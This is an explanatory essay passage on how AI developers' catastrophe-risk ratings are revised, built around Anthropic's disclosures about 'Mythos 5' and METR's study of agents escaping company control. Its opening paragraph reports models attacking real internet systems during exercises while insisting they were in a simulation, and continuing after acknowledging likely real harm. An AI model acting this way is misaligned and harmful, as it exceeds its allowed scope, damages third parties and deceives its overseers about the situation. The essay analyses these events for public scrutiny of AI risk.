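Between the last two ratings, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems on the internet during cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it more obvious that this was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were always trying to solve the exercise they had been set. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it published the transcript so that others could check its verdict.

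Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its rating in August. In a later system card, Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

The incidents revealed a weakness that could contribute to a catastrophe, but they don't prove that the earlier "very low" ratings were wrong, because those ratings concerned catastrophes and none happened. Suppose an observer in June was undecided between a 0.1% and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. She thinks that incidents like these had a 20% chance of occurring by August if the lower figure was right and a 60% chance if the higher one was. After the disclosures, she should be 75% confident in the higher figure, and her overall estimate should rise from 0.55% to about 0.78%. That would justify a somewhat higher risk rating,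 but it wouldn't mean the June rating was unreasonable when she made it.

Anthropic had also anticipated part of this. Its June card warned that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing the goals users gave it, which fairly describes what happened. The card still rated the risk as no higher than for Mythos Preview.

A series of revisions can be more informative than a single one. If an estimate makes good use of the evidence, later news should raise it about as often as it lowers it. All the changes in the table are increases. These may reflect optimism in the earlier ratings, or a real rise in risk, since each new model was more capable than the last. A revised rating for the same model and the same period would be a better test of optimism. The August correction on chemical and biological weapons comes closest to this, and it went in the direction one would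 expect of an optimistic developer, but it is only one case.

A harder problem is that verbal risk ratings can't be scored against outcomes. If a forecaster gives each of 50 models a 0.1% chance of failure per year, five failures would discredit the estimate, but a rating of "very low" could fit almost any record. The wording can also vary within a single document. The summary of the February report calls the risk from automated research "very low", while METR quotes the body as calling it "low for the time being". In August, rud.is described the rating for that risk as staying at "low", so a reader who had seen only the February summary would think it had gone up.

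Risk ratings from different companies are hard to compare, because one developer's "low" may be another's "very low". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape the companies' control. The study covers four weeks from mid-February, and METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Because the same assessor examined all four companies, any differences between them are less likely to come from how each company uses words. However, participation was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

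The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can ask for an external review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the Trust had not asked for one of the August report, even though Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and raised its rating of misalignment in that report.
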